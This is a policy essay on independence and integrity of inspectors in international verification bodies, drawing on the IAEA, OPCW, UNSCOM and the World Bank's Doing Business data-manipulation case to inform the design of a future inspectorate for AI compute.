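# Staff independence and inspector integrity in international verification bodies

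## What inspectors and secretariats do, and what independence requires of them

An international verification body checks whether states keep an agreement and reports what it finds. The best known is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, which checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague does similar work under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and United Nations commissions inspected Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. According to *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026), the IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year across more than 1,300 facilities, and the OPCW has roughly 100 enforcement staff.

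An international verification body authorises its inspectors to enter sites, take measurements, interview people and report. Inspectors belong to the body's secretariat, the permanent staff under a single head, called the Director General at both the IAEA and the OPCW. A governing council of member states oversees the staff and acts on their findings. This council is the Board of Governors at the IAEA and the Executive Council at the OPCW. A government may therefore have a vote on an inspector's findings about its own plant. Rules on staff independence exist to stop governments from using their seats on the council, or their power over their own citizens, to shape what inspectors report.

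### One inspection from start to finish

Verification begins with paperwork that the inspected side prepares. In the nuclear case, described in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026), a facility counts and measures all its nuclear material and lists the type, quantity, location and physical form, with any changes since the last report. IAEA analysts compare that list with what inspectors find on site, and then with everything else they have, including press and scientific literature, the agency's databases, and information that other states volunteer. They draw a conclusion about each state roughly once a year. A state can influence this stage by leaving something out. Cross-checking is the main defence, but it is imperfect because a rival government that volunteers information also chooses what to volunteer.

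Under Article XII of the IAEA Statute, the agency designates inspectors "after consultation with the State", so the state has a say in who is chosen before any visit. On site, the inspectors have a right of access at all times to the places and data they need, and to anyone whose job involves safeguarded material. The state may send officials with them, provided the officials do not delay or impede the work. Escorts who follow this rule still learn what the inspectors asked to see, and an engineer who answers questions with a ministry official in the room will probably answer more carefully.

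Inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who is formally required to pass the report to the Board. But someone in the secretariat must first decide whether a discrepancy amounts to non-compliance, and a private approach from its embassy would help a state most at that point. At the OPCW, some of this private contact is part of the formal procedure. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article VIII The Organization*, the secretariat brings to the Executive Council the doubts it could not resolve in consultations with the state concerned. Consulting first is sensible because a discrepancy may be a clerical error, but it also gives the state a private hearing before the council learns of the doubt.

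At the last stage, states exert influence openly, by voting. The IAEA Board decides most questions by a majority of those present and voting. When it finds non-compliance, it calls on the state to correct it and reports the matter to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. On matters of substance, the OPCW's Executive Council needs the votes of two-thirds of all its members, or 28 of 41. Fourteen members can therefore block a decision by voting no, abstaining or staying away. Staffing rules cannot control how members vote, but they can help ensure that the council receives the report the inspectors would have written without pressure.

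### The duty on staff and the duty on states

The model clause is Article 100 of the United Nations Charter. Under it, the Secretary-General and the staff may not seek or receive instructions from any government or other outside authority. Every member state undertakes to respect the "exclusively international character" of their responsibilities and not to try to influence them. Staff who work under this clause are international civil servants, who owe the duties of the job to the organisation alone. The states' promise matters because pressure usually starts with a government, and a state that pressures an inspector has broken its undertaking even if the inspector resists.

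Article 101 adds that the "paramount consideration" in hiring is efficiency, competence and integrity. Recruitment on a wide geographical basis gets only "due regard", so nationality comes second.

The founders of the IAEA and the OPCW kept this pattern but changed the wording. The IAEA also turned the part that applies to staff into a personal oath, which appears in the 1975 version of *The Provisional Staff Regulations of the Agency*.

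| Text | No instructions from | Staff serve or answer to | Promise by states |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations Charter, Article 100 | Any government or other outside authority | The organisation only | Respect the staff's "exclusively international" role; no attempts to influence them |
| IAEA Statute, Article VII | Any outside source | The agency, whose Director General is under the Board's control | The same, without the word "exclusively" |
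| Chemical Weapons Convention, Article VIII | Any government or other outside source | The conference of member states and the Executive Council only | The same as in the Charter, with inspectors named |
| IAEA staff oath, 1975 | Any government or other outside authority | The interests of the agency only | None |

The IMF and the World Bank have similar duty clauses. Most of the variation in the table is probably accidental, but drafters should notice that "source" is broader than "authority". A company that used to employ an inspector, or hopes to, is clearly a source but only arguably an authority. The broader word therefore looks safer for a body that would inspect privately run data centres.

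These clauses protect staff from individual governments but leave them answerable to governments collectively. OPCW staff are responsible to the conference and the Executive Council, both made up of states, and the IAEA's Director General is "subject to the control of" the Board. This is hard to avoid in an organisation that states own and pay for. But the clauses do not settle whether the council may tell the secretariat what a finding should be, as well as how many inspections to carry out and what they may cost.

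Hiring rules differ in smaller ways. The IAEA Statute also requires due regard for members' contributions, which gives a large contributor an argument for more posts. The Chemical Weapons Convention limits posts, including those of inspectors, to citizens of member states.

New IAEA staff either take the oath before the Director General or sign it. The Director General takes it aloud at a public meeting of the General Conference, where all member states are represented. Staff may keep their national sentiments and their political and religious convictions. They may vote but may not otherwise engage in politics, and they need the Director General's approval to accept a gift or decoration from a government.

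Enforcement is stricter for employees than for states. Under the IAEA regulations, the Director General may dismiss a permanent employee who falls short on integrity, after a special advisory board has reported on the case. Letting a fixed-term contract lapse is easier still, because the holder has no right to renewal. An employee who believes that a government engineered the dismissal can normally take the case, after internal appeals, to an administrative tribunal, a court that hears employment disputes between an international organisation and its staff. Such organisations generally enjoy immunity from national courts, so the tribunal is often the only court available. By contrast, under the IAEA Statute a member state may lose its rights only for persistent violations, and only if the Board recommends it and two-thirds of the General Conference agree.

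### Where the idea came from, and the case against it

In 1919 few people expected an international staff to work. Hammarskjöld's *The International Civil Servant in Law and in Fact* (1961), an Oxford lecture given while he was UN Secretary-General, traces the history from the League of Nations onward. Sir Maurice Hankey, the Allied powers' choice to run the League's secretariat, planned nine national secretaries, each with a national staff. Sir Eric Drummond, who took the post instead, built a single body whose members, in Arthur Balfour's words, were "no longer the servants of the country of which they are citizens". The League's staff rules already contained the ban on instructions, but they could not bind governments. The conduct of fascist Germany and Italy towards the secretariat showed why that mattered, so the drafters of 1945 wrote the obligation on states into the Charter. In London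 that year, most member states also rejected a proposal to require a government's consent before the UN hired one of its citizens.

Nikita Khrushchev made the best-known attack on the idea. His premise, as the journalist Walter Lippmann reported it, was that "while there are neutral countries, there are no neutral men". On 23 September 1960, he complained to the General Assembly that Western states put forward Secretaries-General who suited them and that the UN operation in the Congo had taken the colonialists' side (United Nations, 1960). He objected that one person directed the staff and interpreted every decision, and proposed replacing that person with three, one each for the Western military bloc, the socialist states and the neutral states. He tied the plan to disarmament, arguing that the secretariat had to be ready for when states began to carry out disarmament decisions.

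Hammarskjöld conceded much of this. He said that an international civil servant has sympathies and ideals like anyone else and "is not requested to be a neuter", but must, like a judge, be aware of personal reactions and keep them from influencing official actions. Where a mandate is vague, the official can look to the Charter, international law and past resolutions, and can consult governments, which leaves less to personal judgement. Two weeks later he told a press conference that "there is no neutral man, but there is, if you have integrity, neutral action".

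Hammarskjöld had a stake in the argument, since Moscow was demanding his removal. Oscar Schachter, the legal adviser who helped him prepare the lecture, later described it as a defence of his personal integrity. Hammarskjöld's argument also has a gap, because his final test is whether officials know themselves to be free of bias, which an inspected state cannot check. It can check their conduct, if the body has written procedures and keeps records that others can examine. If conduct is the test, his answer suits an inspectorate better than a Secretary-General with a vague mandate in a civil war, because far more of an inspector's work can follow set procedures.

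The Soviet Union gave up the three-headed plan soon after Hammarskjöld's death in September 1961. *Soviet 'Troika' Plan Dropped*, an Associated Press story from that October in Papers Past, reports that Moscow instead proposed one head who would work with three deputies, none of whom would have a veto. The veto was the main issue for verification, because any bloc could suppress a finding if all three heads had to agree.

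Khrushchev's premise that nobody is neutral can be a workable basis for other arms control arrangements. Each side can send its own inspectors, who do not need to be impartial, and trust only them. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, for example, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years while Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah.

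*Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) uses a dataset from Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre that covers 99 verification mechanisms in agreements from 1959 to 2015. States inspect each other in 58 of the 61 bilateral mechanisms (95 per cent) and in 53 per cent of the multilateral ones. A body created by the treaty inspects in 26 per cent of multilateral mechanisms, and an existing outside organisation in 21 per cent. Using the same data, Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the combined share for institutions at 47.4 per cent, or 18 of 38 mechanisms.

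Both papers came out of a short research sprint in April 2026, and they disagree on whether the 99 mechanisms come from 31 or 33 agreements. They also count a treaty once for each of its separate mechanisms. I would not rely on the decimals in their figures, and I don't think a drafter should either.

These figures show that institutions are common where many states take part, but states still inspect each other in slightly more than half of the multilateral mechanisms. That is weaker support for giving a multilateral AI treaty institutional inspectors than the "strong historical precedent" Andersson Sundén and colleagues see. The count of challenge inspections, which respond to a suspicion, is better evidence. Chennery and colleagues find that institutions handle 9 of 13, although they run only about a fifth of all mechanisms. Thirteen is a small number, but the pattern makes sense because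 an accusation from a rival's own officials is easy to dismiss.

### Four qualities that go by one name

People often use "independent" to mean any of four qualities, and a person can have one of them and lack another. Independence in the strict sense is freedom from instructions. Impartiality is equal treatment of states. Integrity is honesty and freedom from conflicts of interest, and confidentiality is keeping secrets learned on the job.

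Independence, impartiality, integrity and confidentiality are separate requirements, and an inspector can fail one while meeting the others. An inspector who takes no orders from any government is independent, but she is partial if, having grown up beside a hostile neighbour, she reads every gap in that country's records as fraud. An inspector who asks his foreign ministry for instructions breaches Article 100 even if the ministry tells him to treat all states alike and his reports are even-handed, because the article forbids seeking instructions whatever their content. One who takes no instructions and has no favourites still lacks integrity if he records a reading he never took. An honest inspector who gives a journalist an accurate account of a plant's secret process fails only on confidentiality.

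The treaty clauses cover these qualities unevenly. Articles 100 and 101 of the Charter deal with instructions and integrity. Article VII of the IAEA Statute adds a ban on disclosing industrial secrets and other confidential information, "subject to their responsibilities to the Agency", so an inspector cannot cite confidentiality to withhold a finding from the Director General. The IAEA regulations extend the duty of confidentiality beyond the end of employment. Impartiality appears by name only in those regulations. Khrushchev's complaint, however, was about bias, and an official can be biased while complying with the letter of Article 100.

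This affects the choice of remedy. Paying inspectors from the body's own budget makes them less dependent on their governments but does not address an inspector's grudge, for which common procedures and teams of mixed nationality are more promising. Financial disclosure can reveal the shares an inspector owns but will not stop a leak.

### What an inspector would do at a data centre

No international body is publicly known to inspect AI data centres, so the job exists only in proposals. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives one of the fuller accounts. Scher and Thiergart wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that warns of extinction from advanced AI. They assume that there is strong political will for an agreement and that some capable states will try to cheat.

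Inspectors' first task is to count the hardware at a site. Krawec suggests a confidential declaration of the site's chips, processors, memory, storage, networking and cooling equipment, though she rates its feasibility as low until some authority can compel it. Inspectors would then count the AI chips, examine them for tampering, audit the site's security and install cameras to show whether declared chips leave the building. MIRI's *Summary* of the longer report describes this as possible almost immediately with existing technology, if states grant access.

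Checking what the chips did is harder. Suppose an agreement bans training runs above a certain size. The data centre keeps a log of its work, and inspectors re-run a sample of the logged jobs on computers that both sides trust. The site passes if its unverified chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. In an invented example, 10,000 chips supply 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and if inspectors can verify 95 per cent, 360,000 remain unverified. Twenty such sites would together leave 7.2 million unverified, as many as one site supplies in a month. Scher and Thiergart warn that developers may learn to spread a single training run across many small sites, so inspectors would have to add up the unverified hours from all of them.

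A cruder check relies on how the chips are wired instead of on the logs. Engineers could connect chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. The outside links would be fast enough to send text answers to users but too slow for large-scale training. An inspector could confirm the link speeds through physical access and monitoring, without reading any code.

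Inspectors might also witness tests of a model's abilities. The obvious way to cheat is to present a weaker model than the one in use. Secure hardware could show that the code and the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) match those in deployment, although current chips may not withstand a determined state. Even if the model is genuine, it is unclear what the tests prove. MIRI concedes that, as of 2026, AI capabilities are outpacing evaluators' ability to test them. Staff interviews and protected channels for whistleblowers would supplement these checks, and Scher and Thiergart expect both to be effective.

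Most of the technical methods in their report need years of development, and they argue that physical access can often substitute in the meantime. An early AI inspectorate would therefore depend more heavily on its people than a later one. Its inspectors would also need to exercise more judgement. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that sarin has no civilian use, whereas the same cluster of chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so inspectors have to decide whether something is dangerous rather than whether it is present. An inspected state that dislikes such a judgement will find it easier to attribute it to the inspector's nationality or former employer than to dismiss a laboratory result on those grounds.

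## How inspecting a state's computing differs from lending to the state

Governments pressure the staff of lending institutions as well as inspectors, and one case at the World Bank is unusually well documented. The World Bank lends to states for development. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to states that cannot pay their foreign bills and reviews the economies of all its members. Both write assessments that can lose a government money or damage its reputation, though neither sends people to count uranium or chips.

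Sovereign compute means the AI chips, data centres and models that a state owns, controls or treats as a national asset. The founders of a new body to inspect it would first have to work out who would pressure its staff, for what and by what means. The lenders' experience helps with that, provided the founders know where the comparison fails.

Staff at international lenders have much the same duty as inspectors. Under Article XII of the IMF's founding treaty, the Articles of Agreement, the Managing Director and the staff "owe their duty entirely to the Fund and to no other authority", and every member must refrain from all attempts to influence them. Article V, section 5(c) of the World Bank's Articles is nearly the same. Article IV, section 10 adds that the Bank and its officers must stay out of members' politics and base their decisions only on economic considerations.

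An inspectorate could copy that addition by listing the kinds of evidence allowed to influence a finding. A manager who wanted to soften a finding for diplomatic reasons would then have to break a written rule. The lenders' duty clauses are weaker than the UN Charter in one respect, because they do not expressly forbid staff to seek instructions. They also use the narrower word "authority" where the Charter has "source".

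### Where the two jobs differ

A state in a payments crisis needs the IMF more than the IMF needs the state. An inspectorate is in a weaker position, because it needs the state to grant access and can offer little in return except a clean report. Control over chip imports could give it more leverage. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an agreement under which states could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their AI rules. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a single company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced AI chips, so an import ban would hurt most states. But a state that controls part of the supply chain, or already owns a large stock of chips, has less to fear from a ban and is also likely to be among the states most worth inspecting.

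Lenders and inspectors also see different information. The IMF may require figures on reserves, trade, national income and prices, but under Article VIII members need not give detail that would disclose the affairs of individuals or corporations. An AI inspectorate could not work under that exemption. Belfield expects international governance to focus on five to ten of the biggest companies, so nearly every finding would concern a named firm. Inspectors who count chips or re-run logged jobs might also learn how much computing a defence ministry uses, and when. The UN board warns that even a site's location or capacity can reveal other strategic information.

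IMF economists also hold valuable secrets. Someone who knows that a country is about to devalue its currency can make a great deal of money, but the secret is worthless soon after the devaluation, and trading on it may leave traces in the market. Model weights stay valuable for much longer, and a thief who copies them leaves the original in place, so the owner may never find out. Inspectors would therefore face a pressure that lenders' staff meet less often. A foreign intelligence service might want them to bring something out of the building, regardless of what they write in their reports. The inspected state would also have reason to suspect inspectors who had done nothing wrong.

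The consequences of a lender's adverse assessment usually vary with how bad the assessment is. A more pessimistic debt analysis affects how much the IMF can lend, so a government has a motive to argue for a better number. A nuclear or chemical inspector's finding is closer to an accusation, and it can go to the Security Council. AI findings would fall somewhere in between. Scher and Thiergart's count of unverified chip-hours produces a pass or a fail, but it depends on an estimate, and a slightly more lenient judgment about which jobs count as verified could turn a fail into a pass.

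Votes at the IMF depend mostly on members' quotas, which are their financial stakes in the Fund. Members share 5.502 per cent of the votes equally, and quotas determine the remaining 94.5 per cent or so. Changing the number of seats on the Executive Board takes 85 per cent of the votes, so members with a little over 15 per cent can block it. On the governing councils of the IAEA and the OPCW, each member has one vote, so a powerful state has to find other means of influence, such as its share of the budget. Inspectorates depend on assessed contributions, which members are legally bound to pay. Lenders earn interest and fees from borrowers, which makes them harder to deprive of funds but gives them a reason to please good borrowers.

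A government that dislikes a particular IMF economist has no formal veto. The Managing Director appoints and dismisses staff, and the IMF's Articles of Agreement contain no procedure for members to accept or reject the people who visit them. An unhappy finance minister can only complain to the economist's superiors. Nuclear inspectorates, by contrast, give states a say over individual inspectors. If the founders of an AI inspectorate gave states no such say, they should expect more complaints to inspectors' managers.

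The IMF's rules on publication favour the borrower. According to its *Review of Institutional Safeguards* (2022), a member can refuse to let the Fund publish documents about it. The Executive Board still receives those documents, and staff may then change the text only in limited circumstances. A state with secret data centres could reasonably ask an inspectorate to keep technical details out of a public report, but letting the state veto what the governing council reads would defeat the purpose of inspecting.

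### The Doing Business case

*Doing Business* was the World Bank's annual ranking of economies by how easy their rules made it to run a company. With its *Statement December 16, 2020* (2020), the Bank's management published a review of irregularities in the data for four countries and an internal audit of that review. A month later the Bank hired the law firm WilmerHale to find out who had changed the data and why. *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021) reports the firm's findings. Its lawyers collected about five million documents, reviewed the 80,000 most likely to matter and interviewed more than three dozen current and former employees. They did not re-examine the accuracy of the data, which the Bank had already reviewed.

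China ranked 78th in the 2017 edition. From May 2017 its officials told the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, and other senior people that the ranking did not reflect their reforms. Kim and his chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, were then trying to persuade member states to put more capital into the Bank, and they expected China to play a key role.

On 16 October 2017 a leader of the *Doing Business* team approved the final report for printing, with China ranked 85th. The next day Kim's aides met the team's managers in the president's suite and told them to calculate China's score with Hong Kong's data included, which would have raised China to 70th. On 18 October Georgieva took over and ruled the idea out for political reasons. The group then considered counting only the better of Beijing and Shanghai instead of a weighted average, but this would have raised other countries' rankings too.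 The senior director for development economics suggested publishing the real numbers with a long explanation.

A few managers looked for data points that were open to "reasonable question" and could be changed with the "least damage" to the rest of the report. They picked three, on starting a business, legal rights in lending and paying taxes. One involved a Chinese law on secured transactions. Experts disagreed about the law's effect, and no other country had the same one, so a more generous score would not affect any other country's score. The three changes raised China's score by nearly a point and returned China to 78th place. Simeon Djankov, a founder of the report who was then advising Georgieva, answered "Excellent work" and told the team to publish.

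The people accused dispute much of this. In a statement published by the IMF (2021), Georgieva said she disagreed "fundamentally with the findings and interpretations" about her role and denied having asked Djankov to get involved. Djankov told the investigators that he had no part in revising the report and had spent most of the period in London. The Bank's door records show he was at its Washington offices shortly before publication. Kim said his aides might have mistaken his wish to know China's rank for an instruction to improve it, though he thought it unlikely that they had acted on their own. The investigators found no proof that he directly ordered illegitimate changes. Ibrahim (2021), in *US, China and Kristalina*, defends Georgieva and reports that Shantayanan Devarajan, whom he calls the man responsible for the report, says she did not interfere.

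Emails and access records support the account of what changed and who met whom. Kim's and Georgieva's intentions are harder to establish, because much of the evidence is subordinates' interpretation. The senior director recalled that Georgieva thanked him for doing his "bit for multilateralism", which he took to mean not angering China during the capital negotiations. She also drove to a manager's home to collect a printed copy of the report. She told the investigators that she had never visited that employee before and could not recall why she had thought it necessary.

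In the 2020 edition, the pressure started at a lower level of the Bank. A draft list of the most improved countries had Jordan first and Saudi Arabia second. Djankov, by then a director, told the team to find a way to move Jordan out of first place. An employee went to Jordan and found its data correct, so the team raised Saudi Arabia's score instead. One of the changes, to the time it takes to comply with a new tax, also altered the figures for the United Arab Emirates. Djankov said that two officials in the Bank's Middle East department had prompted the change, but both denied asking for Jordan's removal. Saudi Arabia was paying the Bank for advice, some of it on matters that the report scored. The investigators thought a wish to reward the country probably played a part.

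Djankov also ordered the team to leave out three reforms by Azerbaijan, although an internal check had confirmed most of that country's data. He believed that its government had improperly influenced the private-sector contributors who supplied the figures, while several employees thought he held a grudge against the country. He may have been right about the contributors, but the team had no written rule for such changes, so nobody could tell whether this one was justified or came from a grudge.

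Staff made changes they knew were wrong, largely because they saw nobody they could complain to. In the China case, they understood that the orders came from the top of the World Bank. Later, Djankov told a team meeting that he had connections in the ethics office and would find out if anyone complained about him. Short-term consultants were the most afraid, because some would have lost the right to stay in the United States if the Bank had not renewed their contracts. Permanent employees described demotions and missed promotions. Several employees told the investigators that Bank policy forbade late changes of method, but none could produce the text. Romer, who was responsible for the 2017 edition of *Doing Business*, writes in *Recent Timeline for the Doing Business Scandal* that he had been right to worry about how easily people could manipulate the rankings.

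By the time the investigators reported, Georgieva was head of the IMF, and its Executive Board had to decide whether to keep her. According to MercoPress' *IMF Board reaffirms full confidence in Managing Director Georgieva Kristalina* (2021), the directors met eight times on the matter. On 11 October 2021 they declared their full confidence in her. Kurtenbach (2021), in *IMF backs Kristalina Georgieva after report she had ranking data manipulated*, quotes their reasoning that the review "did not conclusively demonstrate" that she had played an improper role. That is a demanding standard of proof, and the investigators could still have been right.

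Governments choose the directors who judged Georgieva. The U.S. Treasury's *Secretary of the Treasury Janet L. Yellen’s Call with IMF Managing Director* (2021) records that Yellen phoned her on the day of the decision to discuss the investigation. Reuters's *IMF board backs Georgieva after review of data-rigging claims* reports that European governments had wanted the matter settled before that week's annual meetings. The head of an AI inspectorate who had angered a large member state could expect similar calls while the council decided whether to keep them in the job.

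The World Bank (2021) discontinued *Doing Business* on 16 September 2021 and promised a new approach. The replacement, *Business Ready*, first appeared in 2024. The Bank publishes its methodology and detailed data, so outsiders can recompute the scores. This follows two of the investigators' recommendations, to document the method and to open the data to researchers. Publication does less to stop a president's office from asking how a country is "coming out" before the scores are final. To address this, Machen and colleagues suggested keeping draft rankings inside the team and having a second person approve contract renewals, so that no single manager could end a consultant's job.

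In each of these episodes, a manager at headquarters gave the order to change a number. Chinese officials spoke to the president, the chief executive and regional managers, and those people or their aides dealt with the team. The investigators explicitly said they were not alleging misconduct by any government official. A clause that forbids states to influence staff did little here, because everything the Chinese officials did could pass as ordinary diplomacy until a manager turned it into an instruction.

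The *Doing Business* case is not evidence that pressure in the field is rare, because the staff compiled the report largely from contributors' answers and seldom worked in guarded buildings under escort. If Djankov's suspicion about Azerbaijan was correct, there was pressure at the source of the data. An AI inspectorate should expect pressure both in the field and through managers. Its founders are more likely to overlook pressure through managers, because rules about visas, escorts and site access do not address it.

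The IMF's review suggests that the problem extended beyond one team at the Bank. About 18 percent of respondents to a staff survey said someone had unduly influenced their work. This figure is rough because respondents decided for themselves what counted as undue. The working group behind the review described such pressure as going beyond an exchange of views, for instance through intimidation, lobbying senior decision-makers or withholding information. It warned that staff who expect pressure begin to censor themselves, which leaves no record for an investigator to find.

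The group followed a staff report through four stages: the department that writes it, the departments that review it, management and the Executive Board. It found that governments may try to pressure management because the Managing Director both heads the staff and chairs the Board. Executive directors also have two roles, as officials of the Fund and as representatives of the countries that elected them. According to an official history of the IMF, their independence from their governments varies greatly. The review was favourable overall, but most of its authors were IMF employees.

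As part of the reforms, the IMF's Board and management agreed to spell out how directors' offices may deal with staff while an analysis is under way. They also widened the remit of the ombudsperson, who helps staff with grievances informally, to cover undue influence by management or the Board. Under the *Code of Conduct for the Members of the Executive Board*, it is misconduct for a director to retaliate against an employee for reporting misconduct. The Fund drew up 71 actions in December 2022. The Board required an independent follow-up, which includes the IMF's *OIA Second Progress Assessment of The Implementation of The Recommendations*.

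### Lenders check figures too

The IMF's work becomes more like an inspector's when a member supplies false figures, because the Fund then has to verify them. Its country teams check incoming data for gaps and inconsistencies. If they doubt a required figure, they ask the authorities to explain it, then consult the Fund's statistics department if the answer is unsatisfactory. If they believe the cause of the problem is something other than a lack of capacity, they inform management, and formal proceedings for breach of obligation can follow. In February 2013 the Executive Board censured Argentina over inaccurate inflation and growth figures.

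The IMF's procedure, like the OPCW's, starts with a private consultation. IMF staff consider the official data of some 20 countries to have serious shortcomings, and most of these countries lack the capacity to do better. Both procedures share a weakness, because somebody has to decide whether bad data come from incompetence or concealment, and a government that has concealed something will naturally claim incompetence. AI inspectors would face the same claim when a data centre's logs had gaps.

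Outsiders can check the figures IMF staff use more easily than they could check an AI inspector's. Under the Fund's data standards, governments publish key statistics on a calendar announced in advance, so investors and rating agencies can notice odd figures or delays. Private economists can collect supermarket prices and compute inflation. Few outsiders could check a count of the chips inside a military data centre, and none could legally check what the chips had computed. If a manager altered an inspector's figure, the inspector might be the only person outside the inspected state who knew. With less public scrutiny to expose such changes, an inspection body has to rely more than a lender does on protecting its inspectors.

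### One body to inspect and to hand out chips

An AI body might have a lender's temptations as well as an inspector's. Belfield's proposed agency would both spread access to AI and its benefits and monitor compliance with safeguards, and the import agreement would reserve advanced chips for states that comply. The UN board describes a related idea, in which only certified developers could use large-scale computing. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, assign the two jobs to different bodies. An "Advanced AI Governance Organization" would set standards and possibly monitor compliance, while a "Frontier AI Collaborative" would promote access. They acknowledge that the jobs could be divided in other ways.

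The main argument for having one body both inspect states and provide them with chips or access to AI is that states need a reason to let inspectors in. Ho and colleagues list incentives to take part among the open problems of a monitoring body, and suggest that access to AI might be one such incentive. A body that hands out chips also knows how many it sent and where, which gives its inspectors a starting figure to check. Two separate organisations would also compete for the few people who understand large AI clusters.

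The World Bank's experience counts against this. The Bank sold advice to the countries it ranked, and most of the employees whom the investigators interviewed raised this as a conflict of interest. Colleagues who advised a country lobbied the *Doing Business* team on its behalf. Apart from the fees, the Bank wanted to show members that its advice worked, and it could cite a better rank as proof. A body that had placed 50,000 chips in a country would have a similar interest in not discovering, a year later, that the country had misused them.

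Separating the two staffs would solve part of this problem. The Bank had already stopped *Doing Business* employees from advising on the indicators they scored, yet several of them said that such conflicts were impossible to avoid. In the China case, separation would have made little difference, because Kim and Georgieva were responsible for both raising capital and the report. Anyone who heads both the inspectors and the allocators will feel the same conflict, however carefully the staffs below keep apart.

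It is therefore safer to have two organisations, or at least two heads who cannot dismiss or overrule each other. The allocators would receive only final findings and have no part in drafting them. This separation would duplicate some work, and probably slow it while both sides recruit from the same small pool of engineers. A shared technical service could maintain the chip register for both, because counting deliveries takes less judgement than determining how the chips are used.

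Even if separate organisations handled inspection and chip allocation, a government that stood to lose chips over a bad finding would still press the inspectors. Tying supply automatically to findings would prevent bargaining over the consequences, but it would also make each bad finding more damaging to the state, so inspectors might hesitate to report small breaches. Graduated consequences, under criteria that members agreed beforehand, would reduce that hesitation. None of these designs would work well for states that make or control advanced chips, because a threat to withhold supply would not sway them.

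### Which of the lenders' rules to borrow

The table sorts the lenders' rules and practices by how well they would suit a body that inspects compute.

| Lenders' rule or practice | Use for a compute inspectorate | Reason, or change needed |
|---|---|---|
| Staff owe their duty to the institution alone, and members must not try to influence them | Transfers | Add a ban on seeking instructions, and cover companies as well as governments |
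| Only listed considerations may affect a decision | Transfers | List the evidence that counts towards a finding |
| A second person approves contract renewals | Transfers | It stops one manager from threatening an inspector's job |
| Draft results stay within the team | Transfers | Include the offices of the head and the council members |
| Terms of engagement for directors' offices | Needs strengthening | Require a written record of every contact about an open case, including contacts by the head |
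| Limits on changes once the Board has the text | Needs strengthening | Start the limits when the inspectors sign, because the *Doing Business* changes came before publication |
| Ombudsperson hears complaints of undue influence | Needs strengthening | Add a route that the head of the body cannot close |
| Confidentiality for market-sensitive data | Needs strengthening | The secrets last longer, and a thief can copy them unnoticed |
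| Open data, so that outsiders can recompute results | Does not fit | Use auditors with security clearance instead |
| No duty to disclose the affairs of companies | Does not fit | Companies run many of the sites |
| A member may block publication | Does not fit | Let the state remove secrets from the public version only |
| Votes in proportion to financial stake | Does not fit | The largest owners of compute would have the most say over findings about themselves |
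| Paid advice to the states under assessment | Does not fit | Leave advice and chip allocation to a body with a different head |

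## Who should employ the inspectors

In the *Doing Business* affair, the people most afraid to object were consultants whose managers could let their contracts lapse. An inspector on loan from a government is vulnerable in a different way, because her government will decide on her next post and the verification body's rules cannot protect her from that decision.

The founders of a verification body can choose among four arrangements. States can inspect each other with their own officials. Governments can lend experts to an international team, which lawyers call secondment if the expert stays in the government's service and has a right or duty to return. The body can hire its own staff. Or it can keep a small permanent core and call on a roster of outsiders, whom it trains in advance and employs only for missions.

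| Arrangement | Who pays | Who promotes | Where the inspector goes afterwards | Skill gained or lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States inspect each other | The inspector's government | The inspector's government | Back to a government post | Each government learns about its rival; other states learn little |
| Governments lend experts | Usually the lending government | The lending government | Back to a ministry, laboratory or armed service | The body gets working specialists at once and loses them when the loan ends |
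| The body employs its own staff | The body | The body | To a job that nobody has promised | Knowledge of sites and old cases builds up; practical skill ages |
| Core and roster | The body, with roster members paid by the mission | The body for the core; outside employers for the roster | Roster members return to their usual jobs | The core keeps the history and the roster stays up to date, but its members may be busy |

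Mutual inspection is easy to enforce between two rivals with comparable things to inspect, because a government that expels the other side's inspectors can expect to lose access for its own. That suited the American and Soviet missile plants. It suits a large group of states less well, since most of them have no experts to send and nothing at home that a rival wants to see. If the two sides disagree about what they saw, other governments have to decide whom to believe. An international staff gives every government the same report, but they all have to trust inspectors whom no single government chose.

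### UNSCOM's borrowed staff

Iraq had just lost a war, so mutual inspection was never an option there. In April 1991 the UN Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, while the IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme. Many people expected the work to take about a year. According to *Observations and Lessons Learned*, a retrospective by UNSCOM's successor UNMOVIC, governments seconded and paid almost all of the headquarters staff and the inspection teams. UNSCOM had no regular budget. It relied on donations and frozen Iraqi assets until 1996, when it began to receive 0.8 per cent of the revenue from Iraq's permitted oil sales.

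Tucker (1996), who had been an UNSCOM inspector, describes the routine in *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment*. Governments assigned hundreds of weapons experts, often from national defence laboratories, for two weeks or more at a time. A team gathered in Bahrain, flew to Iraq, returned to Bahrain to write its report and then disbanded. Its members had the immunities of international civil servants and were instructed to take no orders from any government, but Tucker thought national interests influenced many inspectors' thinking, "if only unconsciously".

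Lending inspectors for short periods also wasted their knowledge. Iraq said that its Al Hakam factory made a bacterial pesticide, but the factory's spray drier could produce particles too fine to settle on crops and about the right size for people to inhale. Only someone who knew the process well would notice this. Tucker therefore valued inspectors who had served on several missions, but UNSCOM often could not get the same people back. Their replacements spent much of their time learning about the sites and the Iraqi staff.

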